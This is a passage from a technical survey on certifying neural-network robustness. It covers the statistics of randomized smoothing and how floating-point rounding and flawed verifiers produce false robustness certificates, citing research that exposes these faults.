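Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that confidence intervals give no guarantee for any single estimate after it has been computed. The paper's own improvement to CERTIFY illustrates this. CERTIFY's lower bound is slightly lower than necessary, and Voráček corrects this by using a random number W between 0 and 1 in the calculation. If all n samples return A, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n), and the procedure's error rate is exactly α. But in one in 1,000 such runs, W is below α, the bound reaches 1, and the certified radius is unlimited. Nobody who saw W would trust that certificate, even though the procedure as a whole is valid.

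### The share of certificates that are false

The probability that a given certificate is false also depends on which inputs the tester tried. Suppose the tester chooses one radius in advance and runs CERTIFY on many inputs. Let b be the share of inputs on which g is not robust at that radius, and t the probability that CERTIFY certifies an input on which it is. By Bayes' rule, the expected numbers of false and true certificates give

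share of certificates that are false ≤ αb / (αb + t(1 − b))

The table applies this to 10,000 inputs with α = 0.001, assuming that CERTIFY certifies every robust input (t = 1).

| Robust inputs | True certificates | Expected false certificates, at most | Share false, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 3,700 | 3,700 | 6.3 | 0.17% |
| 100 | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
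| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The row with 3,700 robust inputs resembles the ImageNet result at radius 1.0, where Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images. In a benchmark like this, reading α as the chance that a certificate is false is roughly right. That reading can be badly wrong when few inputs are robust, for example because the network is weak or the radius is very large. A network that is robust on none of the 10,000 inputs could still receive ten certificates, all of them false.

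These limits are for the worst case, in which every non-robust input is borderline. That is unlikely in practice. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, an input whose true probability of A gives a radius of 0.99 passes a test at radius 1.0 in fewer than one run in ten million. Only inputs even closer to the threshold produce errors at a rate near α. But the tester doesn't know how many such inputs there are, so a rigorous limit has to allow for the worst case.

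### Certifying many inputs

At α = 0.001, certifying 10,000 inputs allows up to ten false certificates on average. If every input were borderline, at least one false certificate would be almost inevitable. Running CERTIFY with α = 0.05/10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ for each input keeps the chance of any error among the 10,000 to at most 5%. This is called the Bonferroni correction. It works even when the errors are not independent, because the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual error probabilities.

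With 100,000 samples, the stricter setting slightly lowers the largest radius that CERTIFY can return, from 3.81σ to 3.67σ. Even α = 10⁻⁹ lowers it only to 3.53σ.

A single certificate that relies on several class probabilities needs the same correction. Delattre and colleagues criticize earlier work, including Voráček's paper, for getting this correction wrong. Their criticism doesn't affect the methods of Voráček's discussed here, which estimate only one probability.

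A benchmark figure such as 49% certified accuracy doesn't require every certificate to be true. It only requires a limit on how many are false. Cohen and colleagues derive one for m test inputs, each certified with its own independent noise. If CERTIFY returns the correct class and a sufficient radius on a share s of them, the true certified accuracy on those inputs is at least

( s − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m) − ln(1/ρ) / (3m) ) / (1 − α)

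Here ρ is the chance that this limit is itself wrong. Subtracting α accounts for the expected share of false certificates. The next two terms allow for a test that happens to contain more false certificates than expected. They come from Bernstein's inequality, which gives tighter limits than Hoeffding's when errors are rare.

For 500 images, s = 49% and α = ρ = 0.001, the formula gives 48.0%. An exact binomial calculation allows for at most four false certificates among the 500, so it subtracts slightly less, 0.8 percentage points. With 10,000 images, the formula subtracts about a quarter of a point. Cohen and colleagues compared the corrected and uncorrected curves on 500 ImageNet images, judged the difference negligible and published the uncorrected figures. This was reasonable, since the correction is small compared with the four-point margin of error from testing only 500 images.

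### Retrying and stopping early

The guarantee covers one planned run per input. Suppose a claim is false but so close to true that each run certifies it with probability 0.001. A developer who reruns CERTIFY until a certificate appears will get one within ten runs 1% of the time, within 100 runs 9.5% of the time and within 1,000 runs 63% of the time. Reporting only the successful run with "α = 0.001" would be misleading.

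Repeated attempts are legitimate if the developer plans them and divides α among them. Voráček describes a scheme by Horváth and colleagues in which the developer tries to certify a chosen radius with 100 samples, then 1,000, then 10,000 and finally 120,000. Each attempt gets a quarter of α, so the total chance of a false certificate is at most α. Easy inputs need only 100 samples.

Changing the sample size along the way causes a similar problem. Suppose f returns A and B equally often on some input, so A has no majority. One calculation after 100,000 samples certifies A in at most one run in 1,000. A tester who instead recalculates the bound after every sample from the 100th onwards, and stops as soon as it exceeds 1/2, certifies A in roughly 3% of runs by the 100,000th sample, about 30 times the stated rate. With unlimited samples, the tester would eventually certify A every time, because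 the observed share of A will at some point exceed 1/2 by any given number of standard errors.

A tester can safely stop early to abstain. If the first ten noisy copies all return different classes, the tester can skip the other 99,990, since abstaining can only reduce the number of certificates. Stopping early because the result looks good, however, can push the failure probability above its stated value.

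### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence lets a tester look at every result and then decide whether to stop or draw more samples, without weakening the guarantee. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true failure probability.

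One of Voráček's two constructions spreads α over an unlimited number of calculations. It updates the interval only when the number of samples reaches a power of two. It assigns α/(k(k + 1)) to the update at 2^k samples, and these amounts (α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on) add up to α. Between updates, the tester keeps using the last interval, which is still valid and not much wider than a new one would be.

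At 131,072 (2^17) samples, the available failure probability is α/306. For α = 0.001, the tester therefore calculates the bound using about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ in place of α. If every sample returns A, the certified radius is only about 4% smaller than it would be with a single planned calculation on the same number of samples.

Voráček's other construction uses a betting game to test whether the probability of A could be as low as p. An imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets on the class of each noisy copy. The payouts would be fair if the probability were exactly p, so a correct bet on A returns 1/p times the stake. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding 1,000 coins in a fair game. If the gambler reaches 1,000 coins at any point, the tester can reject p with α = 0.001.

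The gambler divides the money between A and "not A" according to how often each has occurred so far. If A has occurred in H of t samples, the gambler stakes (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on A. The added half prevents the gambler from staking everything on one outcome and going bankrupt. Since the stakes don't depend on p, the same samples can test every value of p at once.

For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5 requires showing that the probability of A is above 0.841. If every noisy copy returns A, the gambler passes 1,000 coins after 55 samples, while standard practice uses 100,000 samples. A tester who fixed the sample size in advance would need 40, so being able to stop at any time requires 15 more samples in this case.

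On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether an image was certifiable at radius 0.5, compared with 1,976 for the scheme by Horváth and colleagues. At radius 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. The savings apply only when the tester asks about a particular radius. Finding the largest radius the samples can support still takes many samples, and so does deciding a borderline case.

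### High confidence and low failure rates

If no sample fails, ruling out failure rates above u with confidence 1 − α takes about ln(1/α)/u samples. This number grows in proportion to 1/u but only with the logarithm of 1/α, so lowering the failure rate takes many more extra samples than raising the confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Samples at α = 0.05 | Samples at α = 0.001 | Samples at α = 10⁻⁹ |
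|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 | 20,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million | 20.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 6.9 billion | 20.7 billion |

The right column needs about seven times as many samples as the left and makes errors 50 million times less likely. The bottom row needs a million times as many samples as the top.

Software engineers faced this limit long before anyone certified neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) because some safety-critical systems were required to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still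 take about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also found that reliability growth models, which use the record of failures found and fixed so far to predict future ones, still require too much testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered further sources of evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining evidence raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not to the level needed.

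In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that redundant programs fail independently at very low rates. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in ten billion hours. Checking that independence would mean measuring how often both programs fail together, which again takes billions of hours. The assumption is especially doubtful for neural networks, since Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

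Randomized smoothing avoids this limit because it doesn't need to measure a tiny probability. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1.0 only requires showing that f returns A on more than 97.7% of noisy copies, and the theorem then covers every point within the radius. If f returns A on every sampled copy, this takes about 300 samples at α = 0.001 and about 900 at α = 10⁻⁹. The limit applies again at very large radii, which require the probability of A to be extremely close to 1.

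A certificate with α = 10⁻⁹ is therefore no evidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, because the two figures describe different events. The system's failure rate also depends on what inputs it receives and how often g is wrong.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

CERTIFY's guarantee is pointwise, meaning that the failure probability is at most α for each input. The average failure probability over any collection of inputs is therefore also at most α, even if an attacker chose them. A marginal guarantee limits only the average over inputs from a particular population, so the failure probability may be much higher for some inputs than for others.

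Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a quick test that has a marginal guarantee. A majority vote over 50 noisy copies determines the class. The network then runs on one more noisy copy, and the system approves the answer if the score for that class is above a threshold. In the main experiments, the guarantee limits false approvals, where an attack has changed the answer, to 5% of all future inputs.

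The threshold is set by running full smoothing on a few hundred unlabelled images from the population the system will face. Only images that full smoothing fails to certify can count as false approvals. The threshold must be high enough that few of these images pass the quick test.

An attack can raise the chance that an image passes, so the target for clean images must be stricter than 5%. By the half-space bound with σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.14 can raise an average pass rate of 2.7% to at most 5%. The calibration target is therefore 2.7%, with the next, unseen image counted as a false approval. With 500 calibration images, at most 12 uncertified ones may pass, since (12 + 1)/501 is just under 2.7%.

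The results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet were:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified by full smoothing | Approved by the quick test | Approved without a full certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | none | none |

The quick test approves nothing at radius 0.75 because the target falls to 0.08%. Counting the unseen image as a false approval is enough to exceed that target with fewer than about 1,200 calibration images, and the experiments used at most 500.

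The 5% limit applies to all inputs, so the share of errors among approved inputs can be higher. At radius 0.14, the 2.29% of images that passed without a full certificate made up about 4% of all approvals. At the permitted rate of 5%, they would make up about 9%. The difference from CERTIFY is clearer among the inputs that full smoothing does not certify. The quick test approved roughly 8% of them, and its guarantee would allow about 17%. Not all of these approvals are mistakes, since g may be robust on an image that full smoothing fails to certify. But CERTIFY's guarantee allows at most 0.1% of runs on a truly non-robust image to end in a certificate.

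Zargarbashi and colleagues considered limiting the share of non-robust inputs that pass, which would be closer to CERTIFY's guarantee. They rejected this because when a network is robust on almost every input, the estimate depends on only a few images and becomes unstable. The limit they chose instead is easier to calibrate, but the same 5% allows the system to approve a larger fraction of the non-robust inputs when these are rare.

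The averages also combine classes with different failure rates. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 12% of the approved cat and deer images lacked a full certificate, compared with about 4% of the approved ship images. By this measure, between 10% and 11% of test images with scores just above the threshold were false approvals, compared with 0.1% of those with scores in the top tenth.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. In a CIFAR-10 experiment at radius 0, Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 random calibration sets of 500 images each. The false-approval rate averaged 5.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points, so roughly half of the sets produced a threshold with a false-approval rate above the 5% limit. The full certificates used for calibration can also be false, which raises the overall limit to 5.1%.

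An attacker has more opportunity to exploit a marginal guarantee than a pointwise one. The proof assumes that the attacker can alter each image but can't choose which clean images arrive. An attacker who could also choose the images might submit mainly those from the weakest classes. The guarantee also covers only one submission at a time. If an altered image has a 2% chance of passing and the attacker can submit it 50 times with fresh noise, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once.

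Running full smoothing on every image that fails the quick test recovers the lost approvals. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, this combination approved 72.35% of images with an average of 829 runs of the network, less than half as many as smoothing alone needs. It approved 2.29 percentage points more images than full smoothing did. The quick test approved these extra images without a full certificate, so the combined system still has only a marginal guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where a bounded share of errors is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need a full certificate.

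## Where the certified model and the running system differ

The theorems behind exact verification and randomized smoothing assume a network that computes with real numbers, and randomized smoothing also assumes perfectly Gaussian noise. A running system stores every number with a limited number of digits and generates its noise with a program. A certificate that holds for the mathematical network can therefore fail for the program that produces the answers.

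### Rounding and the order of addition

Most networks compute with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The 32-bit format, the usual choice in machine learning, keeps 24 digits, and the 64-bit format keeps 53. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number the format can store.

Because of this rounding, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the order of the operations can change the result. In exact arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. The 64-bit format can store 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 but nothing in between, so a computer that works from left to right rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and gets 0. If it subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ before adding 1, it gets 1. Precision can also change the result. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit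 format.

Each unit in a neural network adds up many products, often thousands, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why this order varies. Parallel processors may combine partial sums in different orders. Software libraries use different algorithms for the same layer depending on the workload, and may merge neighbouring layers to save time. ONNX, the standard file format in which verifiers receive networks, doesn't record the order of operations, so a verifier cannot determine from the file exactly which calculation the deployed system will perform.

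Rounding can also break simple properties of a function. SoftSign, which divides x by 1 + |x|, never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does.

### False certificates from exact verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for certificates that rounding makes false. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on two small image classifiers trained to be robust. They ran each classifier with five routines for its convolutional layers, two on CPUs and three on GPUs.

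Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change an answer only where the network's smallest margin within the radius is close to zero. To find such inputs, Jia and Rinard darkened each test image until MIPVerify could still certify it but would fail if it were darkened by another ten-millionth. They then took a point where the verifier found a nearly minimal margin and randomly changed its pixel values by at most 0.0000002, hoping that rounding would push the margin below zero.

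The search covered 32 images from each of two datasets on five routines, 320 cases in total, and found a counterexample in 82. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82. Because each routine rounds differently, the same certificate can be true on one machine and false on another.

Jia and Rinard reject the precaution of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has proved that such an allowance is large enough for a given verifier and network. A fixed safety threshold on the margin also gives little assurance, because the designer can rescale the network's scores.

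Looser bounds give a verifier some protection against issuing false certificates. CROWN, the bound-propagation method, certified 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to certify an input so close to the limit. This protection disappears when someone designs the network to mislead the verifier. Jia and Rinard built such a network, which CROWN certified, and found counterexamples for all five routines.

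In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) constructed networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. These networks contain backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs, which the verifier does not detect because it handles rounding incorrectly or not at all.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

One response is to make the verifier's own arithmetic rigorous. In interval arithmetic, for instance, the program can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the final interval always contains the exact result despite the verifier's floating-point rounding. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*, and contrast it with practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain every output that the deployed network can produce, whatever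 precision and order of operations it uses.

A verifier's interval can exclude the deployed system's output if the two do the same arithmetic in different orders. For the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, a verifier that subtracts first gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact result. A deployed system that works from left to right outputs 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had also worked from left to right, its interval would have been [0, 2], which contains both 0 and the exact result.

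Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants, the methods that currently provide theoretical soundness, do not in general provide practical soundness. Interval bounds are safe when the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the deployed system. Rounding never makes the smaller of two numbers the larger, so the system's rounded result at each step lies between the verifier's bounds. This argument fails if the system performs the operations in a different order.

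A verifier that uses higher precision than the deployed system can compute bounds that exclude the system's actual output. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, 64-bit interval arithmetic returns exactly 1, while a 32-bit deployment evaluating from left to right outputs 0. A 32-bit verifier that followed the same order would return a wider interval containing both values.

Checking every possible order of addition is infeasible. There are three ways to add three numbers in pairs, but more than 34 million ways to add ten, and a unit may add thousands. Szász and colleagues argue that this kind of problem makes practical soundness much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

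Another experiment ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on handwritten-digit networks altered so that their answers depended on the environment, in some cases on the numerical precision and in others on the order of addition. All ten configurations missed the precision-dependent behaviour and the hardest order-dependent behaviour. Such a network can be certified as robust and still give different answers on the hardware where it is deployed. One such network is enough to show that a verifier isn't practically sound, but the test doesn't show how often ordinary networks behave this way.

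The verifiers that lead the yearly competition also have this problem. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Strictly speaking, their proofs apply to a real-number version of the network rather than the floating-point version that runs.

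### Why added noise can give a smoothed classifier a false certificate

Rounding inside the network is less of a problem for smoothing. Its theorem holds for any base classifier f, so f can be the program that runs, including its rounding errors. The theorem also allows random variation between runs, as long as each output is independent of earlier inputs and outputs. But the deployed f must be the same as the certified one, and moving to different hardware may change it slightly.

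The weak point is the step that adds the noise. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) demonstrate this with a base classifier that takes a single number x. It computes (x − a) + a, where a is 210/255, or about 0.82. It returns class 1 if the result equals x exactly and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, it would return class 1 for every input.

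In floating point, the answer depends on the last digits of x. Floating point can represent small numbers with finer digits than large ones. Adding noise of about −0.81 to 0.82 gives a number near 0.01 that lacks the finest digits possible at that size, so subtracting and re-adding 0.82 leaves it unchanged. When noise added to 0 gives a number near 0.01, that number usually has those digits and loses them in the same calculation. With σ = 0.5, the base classifier returned class 1 for practically all noisy copies of 0.82 but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0.

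The smoothed classifier therefore outputs 1 at 0.82 and 0 at 0, so 0.82 has an adversarial example about 0.8 away. Yet the standard procedure, with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, certified a radius of 1.26 around 0.82. Voráček and Hein used a simpler, weaker bound for this demonstration, and the Clopper–Pearson limit that CERTIFY uses would have given a radius of 1.9. The failure probability α accounts only for unlucky samples, so it does not cover this error. Drawing more samples would only increase the certified radius.

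The theorem fails in floating point because its half-space argument assumes that adding noise to neighbouring inputs can produce the same set of points. This is true in exact arithmetic, but in floating point, adding noise to one input can produce some numbers that adding noise to the other cannot, and a base classifier may treat those numbers differently.

These small mismatches accumulate across an image. For most pixel values, Voráček and Hein found another value at most two brightness steps away with less than a 99% chance of an overlap. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are replaced this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also be a noisy copy of the altered image is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million. Among 100,000 samples, probably none could have come from both images. Without further assumptions about f, the samples then carry almost no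 information about the altered image.

Voráček and Hein showed that a classifier could exploit this on real images. They divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and described a classifier that standard smoothing certifies as correct on all of the first 1,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 3, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to obtain false certificates on a known test set, much as some car makers programmed diesel engines to recognise an emissions test.

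### A repair that needs only a fair coin

Their repair applies to quantized inputs, such as images whose pixels take only whole brightness values from 0 to 255. It rounds each noisy pixel to a whole value before passing it to f, which removes the fractional digits that cause the problem. Rounding followed by f is itself a base classifier, so the smoothing theorem still applies.

Programs that generate Gaussian noise also make rounding errors, so rounding the noisy pixels is not enough for a proof. Voráček and Hein therefore avoid generating Gaussian numbers. A rounded noisy pixel has only a few thousand possible values, and a program can compute the probability of each to as many digits as necessary. The program then draws 64 independent, unbiased random bits, reads them as a whole number, and uses that number to select a value with the right probability. For 100,000 noisy copies of a full-size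 ImageNet image, the chance that any of the selected values is wrong is below four in a million, which is small compared with an α of one in a thousand.

In the one-number example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which doesn't reach the adversarial example. On ordinary networks, the repair has very little effect on certified accuracy. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, four noise levels and nine radii, the certified accuracy of the original and repaired procedures never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, or two images.

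The repair also adds almost no time if the tester reuses one set of noise for every image. Each CIFAR-10 image then takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, compared with 31.7 seconds when the tester draws fresh noise for each image. Reusing noise keeps every individual guarantee valid, but errors on different images are no longer independent. Cohen and colleagues' correction to certified accuracy assumes independence, so it doesn't apply to a test with shared noise, although the Bonferroni correction does.

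Randomized smoothing certificates assume a fair source of random numbers. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered one bit in every 64 from a random-number generator and made smoothing misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency.

### Whether these faults occur by accident

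Most of the striking failures come from networks designed to fail, so they do not show how often an honest developer would receive a false certificate. The best evidence on this comes from Murray, who attacked Lipschitz-based certificates that a program had computed with exact fractions. The program's developers had formally verified it, so its own arithmetic was not in doubt. Murray examined only the effect of rounding in the network, using three normally trained classifiers run in 32-bit arithmetic.

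False certificates existed for all three networks, at inputs very close to the decision boundary and ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The standard radii for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3, at least 70,000 times larger. Murray also searched for counterexamples to certificates for ordinary test images at the standard radii and found none, though the search, like any attack, could have missed some.

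This agrees with the smoothing results, where the repaired procedure certified almost exactly the same images as the standard one, and with Jia and Rinard's 82 counterexamples. Jia and Rinard used ordinary networks but deliberately placed each input at the edge of what the verifier could certify. Their search always succeeded when the starting margin was below about 0.0000008, and the largest starting margin from which it succeeded was 0.0003. If the smallest margins of certified images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about one image in a million would have a margin below 0.000001.

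Faults also arise without an adversary. Jia and Rinard cite reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify returned meaningless values for networks from which researchers had removed unneeded weights. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, verifiers in the yearly competition have also reported false counterexamples, which don't change the network's answer when it runs in floating point. Programming errors in verifiers also cause wrong results, independently of rounding in the network.

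Lower precision reduces the safety margin. When Murray ran the same three networks in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009, several thousand times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic. The largest of these radii is within a factor of 16 of the smallest standard radius.

The results change completely when an adversary controls the weights. Murray modified each of the three networks so that rounding errors in its output grew enormously, by a factor of about a million in the handwritten-digit network. The real-number version of each network hardly changed, so the program went on issuing certificates at the standard radii. Test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Murray then found ordinary test images with false certificates in all three cases:

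| Network | Standard ℓ2 radius | Refuted certificates | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing items (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums because the search was incomplete. Both images in each pair had ordinary whole-number pixel values, so accepting only such images would not have prevented the failures.

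How much rounding matters therefore depends mainly on who supplied the network. For developers who train a network normally, certify it themselves and run it in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is a minor risk compared with the other limits of a robustness certificate. A buyer or regulator who receives a network from someone who wants it to pass has much less reason to rely on a certificate that assumes real arithmetic. The modified networks are about as accurate as the originals, and the program certifies them in the same way, so neither an accuracy test nor the certificate would reveal the modification.

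### Fixing the environment or the number format

One solution is to specify the deployed calculation completely, including the hardware, the precision and the order of every operation. A verifier that follows the same steps with outward rounding gives bounds that hold for that system. Jia and Rinard recommend specifying which implementations a sound verifier's results cover. The certificate no longer applies if a software update or a new graphics processor changes the order of addition.

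Systems designed to remove variation between computing environments lose speed and take considerable engineering effort, according to *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations across different hardware. Some libraries let developers fix the choice of algorithm, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX's own software for running networks does not.

If the calculation is fixed, engineers can in principle apply general software verifiers to the network's actual code. So far this works only for small networks. Murray reports that these verifiers solve few of the problems in a benchmark made for them, whose networks have up to 170,000 parameters.

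Quantized networks avoid the problem of summation order by using integers, typically of 8 bits. Integer addition is exact as long as the total doesn't overflow, so every order gives the same result. But converting a network to 8 bits changes its weights, so a certificate for the original network doesn't carry over, and the verifier has to analyse the integer version itself. This requires different methods from α,β-CROWN's. Examples are integer programming and SMT solvers that model individual bits. For some networks whose weights and activations take only two values, verification becomes a Boolean satisfiability problem.

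Jia and Rinard suggest a compromise that keeps floating-point hardware. Suppose all inputs to a layer and all its weights are multiples of 1/256. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of 1/65,536. If the hardware's total rounding error is certain to be less than half that amount, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, whatever order the hardware added the products in. They add that researchers have studied training and verification much less for quantized networks than for ordinary ones.

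### Lipschitz certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's own method leaves the network in floating point and adds a bound on the rounding error to the certificate. Increasing the Lipschitz constant would not account for this error, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant.

Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the real-number network and treats rounding separately. An input x is robust within radius r if, for every rival class,

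computed margin at x − L × r − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

Here L limits how fast the real-number margin can change. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other point within the radius. The computed margin at the altered input can be smaller than the computed margin at x because of rounding at x, the change in the real-number margin between the two inputs, and rounding at the altered input. The three subtracted terms bound these losses.

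The error bounds build up layer by layer, because each layer can amplify the error it receives and adds new rounding errors in proportion to the size of the values it handles. A classical result limits the error of a sum of n products to about n × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. This bound holds for every order of addition, so the method accounts for the differences in order that ordinary interval bounds miss. The computer-checked version of Murray's proof, however, covers only sums computed one term after another.

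Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, an older verifier that also accounts for floating-point execution. The table shows certified accuracy with and without an allowance for 32-bit rounding.

| Test set | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
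| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 75.4% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 71.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

The comparison favours GPUPoly because Murray let it certify a smaller perturbation set, and because the 32-bit figures come from a modified version that accounts for only part of the rounding error. GPUPoly still loses more because it adds an allowance for each product it analyses, and these allowances grow quickly through the layers.

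Murray's 32-bit figures rely on running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring how far the result differs from the 32-bit run. Without this measurement, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 17.0%. The loss is large because the rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, which for CIFAR-10 is about 207 times the certified radius. For handwritten characters the ratio is 35, and a network with the same architecture loses less than one percentage point without the measurement.

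The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and certified none of the test images for the three modified networks. It takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after seconds to minutes of preparation for each network. But it has been implemented only for fully connected ReLU networks, and it assumes that the hardware follows the standard rounding rules. It doesn't yet cover processors that merge several operations and round only once.

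Another approach is to make bound propagation itself safe for every order of addition. In project slides, the car-parts maker Continental (2026) announced a verifier that does this and listed its publication as upcoming. The verifier comes from the same line of work as the tests of the ten configurations.

Neither method that Murray tested works in 16-bit arithmetic, where u is 2⁻¹¹. For a layer with n = 3,072 inputs, n × u is 1.5, so the permitted error is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the products. Murray's program rejects the CIFAR-10 network in this format, and neither it nor GPUPoly certified any input on the other networks.

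## How another person can check a certificate

A verifier can give two definite answers, and a counterexample is the easier one to check. Anyone can run the network once on that input and see whether its answer changes. If the verifier reports that the network is robust, there is no input to try, so the user has to trust the program unless it also supplies a record of the steps behind the result. Statistical certificates also require trust, because most people who rely on one did not draw the samples themselves.

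Even checking a counterexample requires agreed rules. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted inputs that broke a problem's constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool might prove the original property while another refuted a slightly looser version. In 2026, the organisers ran every submitted input on one fixed version of the reference software and required each input to satisfy the input limits exactly. If the network's output missed its condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input kept its points, but the organisers did not use that result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

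### False proofs from leading verifiers

A false proof is hard to detect when nobody knows of a counterexample, so Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted counterexamples in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small classifiers to give a wrong answer at chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else nearby. They discarded every planted counterexample that strong attacks could find, which left 206. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, while the perturbation radii were 0.5 and 0.2.

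A verifier that reports a proof for any of these 206 problems is wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each issued ten false proofs when splitting on ReLUs and fewer when splitting on inputs. The 2023 version of Marabou, a verifier that grew out of Reluplex, issued 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou issued none, but neither could process the 20 vision transformer problems, on which the 2023 version of Marabou issued 19 of its 29 false proofs.

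The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that the window in an average-pooling layer always moves by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the fault. Because verifiers that share code can share errors, their agreement is weak evidence that a result is correct. SuperSimple, the basic entry in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA.

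The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the link to an external solver. The same version claimed a proof for every vision-transformer problem at VNN-COMP 2023. No tool found a counterexample to any of those problems, and the claims were not found to be unsound until later.

### How the competition treats wrong answers

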